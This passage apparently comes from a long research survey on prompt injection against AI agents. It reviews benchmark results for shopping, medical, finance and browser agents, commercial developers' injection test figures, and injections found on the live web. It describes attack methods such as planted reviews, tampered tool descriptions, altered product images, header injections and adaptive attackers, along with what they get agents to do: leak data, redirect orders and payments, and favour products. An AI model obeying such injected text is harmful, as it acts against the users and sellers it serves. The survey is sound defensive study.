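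Kearns compared a basic version of the application with a redesign that restricted each agent's tools and data. The redesign lowered the success rate of attacks with goals outside the report, such as leaking data, from 21.7% to 2.5%. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. The published percentages imply that each version faced 80 attacks on the diagnosis, and that their success rate fell only from about 59% to 40%. The agent has to write a diagnosis to do its job, so limiting its tools cannot prevent a wrong one.

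Kearns grouped the attacks by goal only after the experiment, so the comparison is exploratory, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be an artifact of the grouping. Such an attack might also require a staff account to write in a patient's record, or access to a system that feeds data into it. Either is much harder to obtain than a customer account on a shopping site.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 injection trials on six industrial document tasks, again without a browser. The average success rate ranged from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for both product descriptions and quality inspection. The published averages imply 500 trials per task, so the 11-point difference is probably real, at least for the documents and models in the test. According to the study, the type of injection mattered more than the task. Attempts to falsify the content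 succeeded most often on every task, but their success rate still ranged from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. The effect of the task therefore depends on the attacker's goal, and averaging over all goals hides much of it.

### Page layout and who can write where

Most of the finance results in DTap involve an attacker who could do more than write on a web page. The attacker could change the content that agents read, such as emails, news and reviews, and also the descriptions that tell agents how to use their tools. With GPT models in the OpenAI Agents SDK, attacks that changed only content succeeded in 1% to 4% of finance cases, those that changed only tool descriptions in 47% to 55%, and those that changed both in 51% to 79%. Chen, Liu and colleagues think agents trust tool descriptions as if they were official documentation.

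An outsider who posts a comment about a share price cannot normally change a tool's description. For that attacker, 1% to 4% is a much better estimate of the success rate than the 35.9% and 40.4% in the main table. Across all the benchmark's domains, attacks through content alone succeeded in 19.7% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.2% with GPT-5.4 and 26.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 31.4%, 41.7% and 63.4% of cases, respectively. The models differed much less when the attacker could only write content, so part of the large gaps between them in finance probably comes from how readily they follow instructions in tool descriptions.

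The browser domain has the same problem. Its agents could click, type, take screenshots and fill in saved passwords, so they resemble web agents more closely than the agents in the other domains do. But many of the attacks used tool descriptions, either to give the instructions directly or to send the agent to a malicious website. Injections in product reviews worked less well than either method and rarely got agents to take harmful actions unrelated to the shopping task. The browser column therefore overstates what an ordinary reviewer could achieve with these attacks, though attacks with goals closer to that task could succeed more often.

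Having more places where outsiders can add content does not necessarily make a domain easier to attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that agents were more vulnerable in environments built around email and messages, even though DTap's copies of Gmail and Google Calendar have fewer such places than its copy of Yahoo Finance. Messages often ask the recipient to do something, so an injected request may seem normal in one. Instructions are less expected in a comment below a share price.

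Layout can produce similar effects within one website. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, buttons worked far better than links, and text in the section that the agent needed worked far better than text elsewhere. If a benchmark's medical sites have more prominent buttons than its finance sites, it may report a difference between domains that was caused by design. None of these comparisons keeps layout, goal and writing access the same across domains, which would be the most direct way to separate the effects.

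### The same kind of goal in different services

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) allows a more direct comparison between domains because it used the same procedure and a similar goal for each type of service. The attacks tried to extract profit from customer-service agents. They succeeded most often against airline support, at a rate of about 56%, several times the rate in some other services.

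The study also calculates the uncertainty of each difference. For a service $s$, the difference is

$$d_s = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{airline}} - \mathrm{ASR}_s$$

A bootstrap then resamples the recorded results many times and recalculates $d_s$ for each sample. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. Every interval was above zero, so sampling noise could not easily explain why airline support had a higher rate than each of the other services. This method compares domains better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. The result still describes only one airline scenario, and another airline's agent could have different rules about refunds or different tools for granting them.

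These rates also don't measure how often an agent meets an injection. If $q$ is the probability of meeting one during a task and $p$ is its chance of success, the risk per task is $q \times p$. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found elevated rates of injections on websites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services. Suppose one shopping task in 1,000 met an injection that worked 5% of the time, and one banking task in 100,000 met an injection that worked 50% of the time. An agent would then fall for an injection ten times as often per shopping task as per banking task, although each successful banking attack might cost the user far more.

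## Attacks on shopping agents

In an online purchase, the buyer wants a good kettle at a low price, each seller wants to sell its own kettle, and the shopping platform wants fees and a reputation for fair rankings. To compare products, an agent has to read reviews, ratings and product data from outsiders.

An attacker can benefit from manipulating a shopping agent even if the agent cannot buy anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that only summarises reviews, where an attacker could still use a review to boost one product or discredit others. The platform can also work against the buyer. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in environments where the platform gains from a ranking or sponsored placement that is bad for the user. Most of the evidence below concerns attacks by sellers and reviewers where the platform is neutral.

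### StakeBench

The most detailed results come from StakeBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026 in *Who Pays the Price?*. It uses a working shop from WebArena, where agents can search, read reviews, check out and manage orders. The researchers wrote 13 templates for indirect injection, all placed in product reviews, and 9 for direct injection. They applied each template to 12 product categories, making 264 cases.

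Each case ran three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. The four agents were Browser Use and NanoBrowser, each tested separately with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate parts for planning and navigation.

| Agent | Indirect injection succeeded | User's task disrupted by indirect injection | Direct injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
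| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Direct injection, the reference condition, worked better than indirect injection on every agent. The model's effect on indirect injection depended on the software around it. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in Browser Use.

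GPT-5 judged the runs from the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. People independently labelled half of the runs without knowing which agent had produced them. They agreed with GPT-5 on attack success in 90.66% of cases and on disruption of the user's task in 89.74%. This agreement is high enough to support conclusions about large differences, but not about the one-point difference between the two models in Browser Use. Depending on the agent, disruption was 16 to 27 percentage points more frequent under attack than in 60 baseline cases in an unmodified shop.

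The success rates for indirect injection are far above the 0% to 17% for completed attacks in WASP, probably in part because of the freedom that users gave the agents. The researchers revised the users' requests until agents could reliably complete them in the clean shop, and some of the final requests allowed the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. A separate test used an attack meant to make the agent buy a different product. The attack succeeded 77.78% of the time with the full request, 65.97% when the request no longer authorised the agent to complete the purchase with the account's default details, and 61.11% when it no longer described the task as urgent.

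The choice of templates may also have raised the rates. Wang and colleagues discarded many candidates after pilot runs on other models and kept those that were plausible and "reliably executable", so the results do not measure how often an average malicious review would work.

### Four possible outcomes

StakeBench records separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task. Together, these give four outcomes:

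| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack failed** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeded** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

Stealthy parasitism, the equivalent of dual-goal success in *WebTrap*, is the hardest to notice. Wang and colleagues publish the ASR and the task deviation rate (TDR), which is the share of runs with a disrupted task. These two rates set a lower limit on how often an attack succeeded without disrupting the task:

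$$P(\text{attack succeeded, task completed}) \ge \mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{TDR}$$

Indirect attacks on users succeeded in 50.0% of runs and disrupted the task in 18.6%, so at least 31% of runs were stealthy, meaning the attack succeeded without disrupting the task. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 58.3% of runs and disrupted the task in 36.8%, so at least 21% were stealthy.

The next table groups the results by the attacker's goal. Each rate is an average over the four agents, calculated from the published results for each template.

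| Main victim | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Publish order or payment data | 16.7% | 38.2% |
| User | Publish personal data | 18.1% | 44.4% |
| User | Buy the attacker's preferred product | 77.1% | 10.4% |
| User | Change the delivery address or another order detail | 55.6% | 4.2% |
| Seller | Give a biased assessment of a product | 92.4% | 6.3% |
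| Seller | Post a bad rating or review | 41.0% | 85.4% |
| Seller | Cancel the purchase | 79.2% | 18.8% |
| Seller | Place several orders instead of one | 29.2% | 45.8% |
| Platform | Keep the agent moving between products | 55.6% | 71.5% |

### Harm to buyers, sellers and the platform

Attacks on users were stealthy mainly when they changed what the agent bought or where the order went. With one template for tampering with orders, NanoBrowser running Gemini made the attacker's change in 83.33% of runs, and the judge did not count the user's task as disrupted in any of them. The agent still placed an order, so a check for that alone would miss the attack, and the user might not find out that the order was going to a stranger until it failed to arrive.

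The disruption rate for induced purchases is low partly because buying the attacker's product counted as completing the task if the user had allowed a substitute. In such cases, as in the kettle example, most of the harm may fall on the other seller.

Attacks on sellers succeeded more often than attacks on users, but the eight-point gap depends on which goals were tested. A biased assessment is easy to obtain because the agent only has to repeat the reviewer's view. Without the biased-assessment template, the average for sellers would be 51.5%, almost the same as for users. Getting the agent to cancel was also easy, and in at least one of the two cancellation templates the user had told the agent to decide between buying and cancelling based on the reviews. The low success rates for publishing private data lower the average for attacks on users.

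GPT-5 published private data in one of 144 runs, while Gemini did so in 11% to 53% of runs, depending on the agent and the type of data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents did not reliably resist any attack goal, which is true of the four agents together but not of every model.

GPT-5's resistance to other goals varied widely with the injected text. In Browser Use, it changed the order in 2.78% of runs with one tampering template and in 88.89% with the other. A benchmark that used only one of these templates would therefore have produced a very different estimate of the agent's vulnerability depending on which one it used.

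The results on platform harm are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds: false claims of authority, unauthorised actions, skipped procedures and endless loops. Only loops have their own attack template, in which reviews on each product in a chain send the agent to the next. The researchers assigned the other three kinds in advance as labels on the existing templates, and every indirect attack on a user or seller has at least one of these labels. Their finding that platform harm is a near-universal by-product therefore follows from the labels, not from a separate measurement.

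### Four controlled tests

In one test, Wang and colleagues varied how closely the attacker's preferred product resembled the one the user wanted. When the two products belonged to the same category, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs with Browser Use and 79.17% with NanoBrowser. When they belonged to different categories, the rates fell to 30.56% and 27.78%, which fits the earlier results on near-target injections. When the attacker's goal was not a purchase, the attack succeeded in 5.56% of runs with Browser Use and 27.78% with NanoBrowser, which also failed to complete the user's task in almost half of the runs.

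Another test changed where Browser Use started. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began on the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it began at the injected text. Wang and colleagues inspected the runs and attribute the gap to agents that failed before they reached the injected text. They warn that a more capable agent may be more exposed because it will reach that text more often.

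However, failed tasks may explain only part of the gap. The full-task rate matches Browser Use's rate for similar products, where the user's task was disrupted in only 12.50% of runs. If both rates come from the same runs, the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed in at least a sixth of them. The agent may have bought the original product without reading the malicious review, or read the review and ignored it.

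The researchers also tested whether a mismatch between a review and its star rating makes an attack less successful. They paired a malicious review meant to cause a cancellation with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. With GPT-5, the high rating reduced the success rate from 55.56% to 19.44%. With Gemini, the rate was 86.11% in both cases. GPT-5's lower rate offers little protection against a real attacker, who can easily choose a rating that matches the text.

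In the last test, Browser Use with GPT-5 had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, and the researchers added false promotional badges to the picture of the least popular pack. The agent chose this pack in 10% of 30 runs with the original picture and in 76.67% of 30 runs with the altered one. When the pack also had a low rating, the agent chose it in 23.33% of runs (7 of 30). Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings weaken the effect without removing it, but 7 choices in 30 are not clearly more than 3 in 30, and they did not test the ratings with the original picture.

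A picture can also mislead an agent without visible badges. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered a picture of a candy watch so that a model would represent it much like a picture of an Apple Watch. When they used the altered picture as a product image, the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the product as "more premium" than its competitors. The attack can therefore work on a commercial agent, but this demonstration doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

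### Marketplaces where agents trade with agents

In StakeBench, the agent uses a shop built for people. Other researchers have studied marketplaces where the seller is an agent too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the largest such test covered here, Microsoft researchers simulated customers' agents that search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay.

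The businesses' descriptions contained either honest text, persuasion or a prompt injection. The persuasion used false credentials, invented popularity or alarming claims about competitors. The basic injection told agents to choose the business, and the strong one added a false emergency and invented scandals about the business's competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no response to any of the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the strong injection. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections redirected all payments to the manipulative business, according to Microsoft's summary of *Magentic Marketplace*. False credentials and invented popularity also increased the payments it received from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The models tested are no longer current, and the businesses and customers were synthetic.

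In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that every model, including those that resisted injection, strongly favoured the first offer it received. Models accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. A business dealing with an agent running Sonnet 4.5 would therefore gain more from replying quickly than from either injection.

An injection can change a shopping agent's choice of product before payment begins, so secure payment systems do not solve the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records of what the user wants, what is in the basket and what the user has agreed to pay. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on this protocol with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. A product with an injected description ranked first in all 10 trials, while no irrelevant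 product ranked first in 10 trials without an injection.

With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 72% to 100%, and it applies to only one request and one model. Ranking first also did not guarantee a sale, because the user still had to approve the basket. In a separate test of direct injection, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analyze the protocol and likewise conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

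An injection can also change who gets paid. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), the description of a payment service falsely presented a transfer to the attacker's account as marketplace policy. Several widely used commercial models followed the false policy, but others, including the small Claude 3 Haiku, recognised the attack and refused.

These attacks can work only if the agent finds the attacker's listing. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks in a simulated three-stage product search. A search engine picked ten products, a language model re-sorted them, and the same model recommended three of the top five. Earlier researchers had usually tested only the recommendation stage, with the attacker's product already in the model's input.

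The injected text often made a listing harder to find. Among products ranked tenth before the attack, about a fifth no longer made it past the search engine. When the injection was a plain command to the model, the share was about 41%, because the added text diluted the words that matched the customer's search. Listings that did get through often benefited when a model re-sorted the results, since that model also read the injection. Over all three stages, gradient-based attacks succeeded in less than 2% of cases, while attacks written and revised by a language model remained effective. A malicious review on a product the user has asked for by name, as in StakeBench, does not have this problem.

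### Injection and ordinary marketing

Some text that sways a shopping agent is ordinary advertising, which gives reasons to prefer a product and leaves the choice to the reader. An injection is meant to take over the choice, for example by giving the agent an instruction or posing as the shop. Many attacks fall between the two, such as the false badges on the Pepsi picture, which contained no command but would be dishonest in any shop.

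StakeBench has two indirect templates for induced purchases. One relied on false authority and succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The other mainly claimed that a different product was better and succeeded in 76.4%. Comparing these results with those from honest reviews that recommend the same substitute would help show how much of the success comes from the manipulation.

Persuasive claims can lead shopping agents to overspend. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), text planted in search results and on product pages praised premium products. An agent that was supposed to spend as little as possible chose an item for $49.99, although it had seen a price of $13.71. The researchers call these texts injections, but the claims they quote resemble ordinary advertising.

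*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes a way to measure ordinary marketing in money. The researchers let an agent choose between two products, one of which carries a marketing cue, and raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. If $P(\Delta)$ is the share of choices it wins at an extra price of $\Delta$, the cue is worth the $\Delta^*$ for which

$$P(\Delta^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

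The study covers seven models and 113,472 trials. Measuring a cue's effect in money is more informative than reporting its success rate, because a cue that wins most choices between equally priced products might be offset by a price difference of only a few cents. The same method can estimate the monetary value of being listed first, a position the platform controls.

Sellers also rewrite their listings to suit language models, which is called generative engine optimisation. *E-GEO* (2025) studies this practice in online shopping and treats prompt injection as a parallel line of research. The rewriting can become misleading even if nobody intends it. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents wrote descriptions of software tools for other agents to choose from. The writing agents' instructions didn't mention competitors or honesty, and over many rounds these agents made bigger claims about the tools.

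*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests optimisation and injection side by side to separate their effects on agents that research and compare products. Only one of its attack conditions combines the optimised text with instructions addressed to an AI, so comparing it with the optimised text alone shows what the instructions contribute.

Agents that resist injection can still be persuaded by strange arguments. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) had buyer agents haggle with seller agents over coffee beans, using tactics that a language model had derived from Wikipedia articles. One buyer, for example, invented a treaty that capped the price. Sellers running Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, those running GPT-5 in 0.5% and those running Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. GPT-5 never agreed to a loss in 1,000 negotiations without these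 tactics. The buyers used bad arguments rather than hidden instructions, and a seller has to be able to hear and reject bad arguments.

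## Commercial browser agents and injections found on live websites

Most of the success rates so far come from agents that researchers built themselves and ran on copied or simulated sites. A commercial browser agent also has filters around its backbone model, and its developer can change the model or the filters at any time. The developer can best measure how often injections succeed against the finished product, but few developers have published that rate.

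### Anthropic's browser tests

The most detailed published attack success rates are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. The browser test covers 110 environments that Anthropic kept out of training. The model ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser, and read the injected pages as screenshots or text. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, so a low rate can't result from runs where the agent never saw it. A program checked whether each injection succeeded.

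Professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, developed the injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then used them on four newer models, with ten attempts in each environment. The test therefore measures how well finished attacks transfer to newer models. The attackers could not revise an injection after seeing how Fable 5.1 responded.

Each model ran once without safeguards against injection and once with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set. Auto mode checks what the agent reads for injected instructions and separately checks what the agent is about to do. Cowork always checks what the agent reads, so customers can't use the version without safeguards, and its rates describe only the model. The other rates describe the product when auto mode is on.

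An earlier Anthropic test, published with Claude Opus 4.5, covered the company's browser extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment and adapted its injections. The success rates include only attacks that the model encountered.

### What other developers publish

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic had tested injection in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 contained a single injection score, from a test of known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection results. Meta, whose models are open, used the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, which do not involve a browser. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the comparison.

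Perplexity researchers helped produce the adaptive attack rates in *BrowseSafe++*, but those rates are for seven backbone models from other companies in a sandbox, not for Perplexity's browser, Comet.

| Developer and model | Attacker and attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Injections made against Opus 4.7, 10 attempts in each of 110 environments | 2.64% of attempts, 10 environments | 0% |
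| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Same | 2.09% of attempts, 7 environments | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 0.28% of attempts, 2 environments | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Same | 6.04% of attempts, 18 environments | 0.09% of attempts, 1 environment |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 13.8% of attempts | 1.9% |
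| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same | 12.0% of attempts | 2.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks on connectors, single score | No browser rate | No browser rate |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | No injection test | No rate | No rate |
| Perplexity, Comet | Tests of backbone models only | No rate for the product | No rate for the product |

Without a published figure for Gemini in Chrome, customers can't compare its security numerically with that of Claude in Chrome. The missing figure isn't evidence that Gemini in Chrome is secure or insecure, since Google may well have tested it internally without publishing the results.

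Even Anthropic's figures go out of date quickly. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model is better than before at resisting injections in web pages and tools, but worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in themselves, a case Greshake and colleagues had placed between direct and indirect injection. An employee who copies a passage from a website into the chat could be at greater risk than one who lets the agent open the page.

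### How much a zero can show

Auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. If the true success rate is $r$ and the $n$ tests are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for $r$:

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The ten attempts in each environment are not independent, so it is safer to count environments than attempts. With $n = 110$ environments, the data are compatible with a success in up to 2.7% of similar environments. Counting every attempt ($n = 1{,}100$) would put the limit at about 0.3%.

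Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 obeyed an injection in 29 attempts, all in 10 environments. If every attempt had had the same 2.64% chance of success, about 26 environments would have had at least one success, so the successes were strongly clustered. An attacker who finds a weak combination of page and task can therefore expect a higher success rate than average, but on most other pages ten attempts are no better than one.

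The attacker is a larger source of uncertainty. In the same system card, Anthropic reports tests in which the security company Gray Swan attacked coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. The company then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's reasoning on and no injection safeguards. The computer-use tests had 14 scenarios, also with 200 attempts at each.

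| Model | Browser | Computer use | Coding, first attacker | Coding, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0.07% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0.18% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2.25% | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 2.50% | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios, and the only intended change was the attacker. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because a real attacker would not know the exact scenarios and would risk detection after so many attempts. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but it does much less to defend a low rate, since the first attacker had also trained on the test scenarios and still found only a small part of the attacks that could succeed. Nobody has published results equivalent to the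 last column for Anthropic's browser products, so the 0% rates with auto mode apply to a fixed set of injections that skilled people wrote for an older model.

Sonnet 5 illustrates the same problem in the browser, with two different results that can both be right. It followed an injection in 2 of Anthropic's 110 environments, while the adaptive attack in *BrowseSafe++*, revised against Sonnet 5, succeeded in about 31% of tasks.

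The best model also depends on the setting. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates in the browser and coding tests, but it did far worse than Fable 5.1 in computer use. Each setting had its own attacks, so comparing the columns does not show whether browsing is safer than coding.

### One product, several models

A product's name doesn't always identify the model that reads the page. When a safety filter in Fable 5.1 flags a request as possibly related to cyberattacks, the system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and requests related to biology go to Opus 5. The system rerouted 16% of attempts in the browser test, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Of those 21, 20 were against Opus 4.8.

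Anthropic gives the share of attempts that went to each model, so their failure rates can be estimated separately. Opus 4.8 answered about 121 attempts and failed in 20, or about 17%. Fable 5.1 answered about 924 and failed in 8, or less than 1%. These estimates suggest that a filter meant to prevent misuse made the product easier to hijack by sending some pages to a weaker model. However, the two models faced different attacks, and those that triggered the filter may have been harder to resist. The only successful attack on Fable 5 with auto mode also followed a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and says it is working to mitigate them.

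The pattern was more extreme in coding. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the first test, and all the stronger attacker's successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly in the second test led to a successful attack.

Gray Swan discovered that earlier system cards had mislabeled some runs as being without reasoning, when a changed default setting had left reasoning on. The September card contains corrected results. Such a mistake could change a comparison considerably, since reasoning lowered the computer-use rate for Opus 5 from 3.57% to 0.18%.

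### Comparisons across developers and over time

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that covers several developers' models. It created the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions to hijack agents, keeping attacks that had worked on many models. The 37 scenarios involve coding, tools and computer use, with harms such as leaked data and unauthorised payments. The benchmark has no separate browser scenarios.

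According to Anthropic, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Opus 5 in 4.8%. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection, while other companies' public services may have had some switched on, which would tend to favour those companies. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model work better on that model. These precautions make the comparison more credible, but the figures still come from one of the companies being compared.

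Changes to the benchmark also make results hard to compare. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. The September card lists 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. Between the two publications, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began including answers from the older models that take over flagged requests. The higher figures therefore don't necessarily mean that Opus 5 became less secure.

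The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios, and suggested that the model might have solved browser-based injection. In the September card's 110 environments, attacks on Opus 5 again never succeeded with auto mode, but they succeeded in 7 environments without safeguards. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8, a 31% hijacking rate before safeguards engaged, could refer to attempts or to environments. Those two rates can differ by a factor of three or more in Anthropic's own results, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts and 9.1% of environments.

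OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's 0% attack success rates are consistent with this, because they show only that a particular product stopped particular attacks. Other attacks could still succeed.

### Outside tests of commercial browsers

Independent researchers can test the finished product without the developer's cooperation, but they usually can't see or disable its filters. Researchers at the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers, which have an agent built in. In four of them, an injection could expose data across sites, because the agent can carry data between sites that the browser normally keeps separate.

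LayerX, a company that sells browser security, tested six tools in June 2026 and obtained data from all six. LayerX has a commercial interest in showing that browsers need more protection, so its choice and configuration of the tools deserve close scrutiny. The result is still useful evidence because whether data left a tool is a matter of fact.

"Four of seven" and "six of six" are shares of products found vulnerable, not attack success rates. If testers keep trying until an injection succeeds, a browser where it works in half of all attempts counts the same as one where it works in one attempt out of 500.

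A product that resisted 99% of attempts would still have about a 95% chance of being listed as vulnerable after 300 independent attempts. To measure a success rate rather than just show that an attack can work, testers would have to choose the attacks and tasks in advance, run each a set number of times, and publish failures as well as successes. They would also have to report whether the user had to approve any step, because a leak that requires a careless click is less serious than one that doesn't.

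The three browsers in which the Washington researchers did not expose data across sites may also be vulnerable. A different injected text might have worked, or the agent might not have been capable enough to complete the attack, as was often the case in WASP.

A single demonstration can disprove a claim that an attack is impossible, and it shows what an attacker could gain from a real product. It can establish that a commercial browser, with its current filters and a real login, will carry private data from one site to another, which a success rate on a simulated site cannot do. Developers can also use a demonstration to find the missing safeguard, even if the attack rarely works. Once they change the product, however, the demonstration applies only to the old version, and a new test is needed to show whether the change stopped the whole class of attacks or just the injected text used in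 the demonstration.

### Injections in a crawl of the public web

Developers and outsiders both test agents with injections they placed themselves, so their results don't measure how often an agent would encounter one on an ordinary website. The largest attempt to find out is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026. It searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

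The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched for all of them at once, because running a language model on every page would have cost too much. Many matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore grouped similar matches, and two reviewers decided whether the text was meant to instruct an AI system or only discussed such instructions. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were injections, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

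That is about one page in 124,000, or one host in 87,000. The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. They used these only to study the kinds of injection, not their frequency, because they had retrieved only servers that matched a phrase. Together, the three sources contain 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections came from the site's own operator, 17.6% were in material that others had supplied, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts, although academic studies concentrate on reviewers and commenters. Commenters make up a larger share when hosts are counted instead, with 81 of the 285 hosts (28%), compared with 179 for operators and 25 for suppliers of material. The two counts differ because an operator can put the same line on thousands of pages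 with one change to the server, while a commenter typically writes on one page at a time. The host count is therefore the better measure of how many sites have a problem with users' posts.

More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page. Browsers don't display headers, and an agent that receives only a screenshot, an accessibility tree or the page's HTML doesn't see them. Injections in headers can still reach a model if a program collects web pages and passes it the full response. Other injections were in comments in the page's code or text too small or faint for a person to notice.

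### What the injections are for

The researchers inferred each injection's purpose from its text and could assign more than one, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
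| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* classifies disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive, but in practice these categories overlap. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have injections of both the first and second kinds. Many site owners apparently try to stop companies from collecting their text by making the collecting program produce nonsense, which from their point of view is self-defence. Programs that collect data were the main target overall.

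Injections meant to detect an AI typically ask it to include something unusual in its response. Site owners use them in sign-up forms, forums, support chats and job applications, where a person would not see the request or would ignore it. A smaller group of 598 injections works as a trap, for example by asking the AI to contact an address that no human would use.

Such a defence can also affect an agent working for a legitimate user. For example, a job applicant who uses an agent to fill in a form may be rejected because the agent followed an instruction to reveal itself. This counts as a successful injection because the agent acted against its user's interests, though many people would side with the employer.

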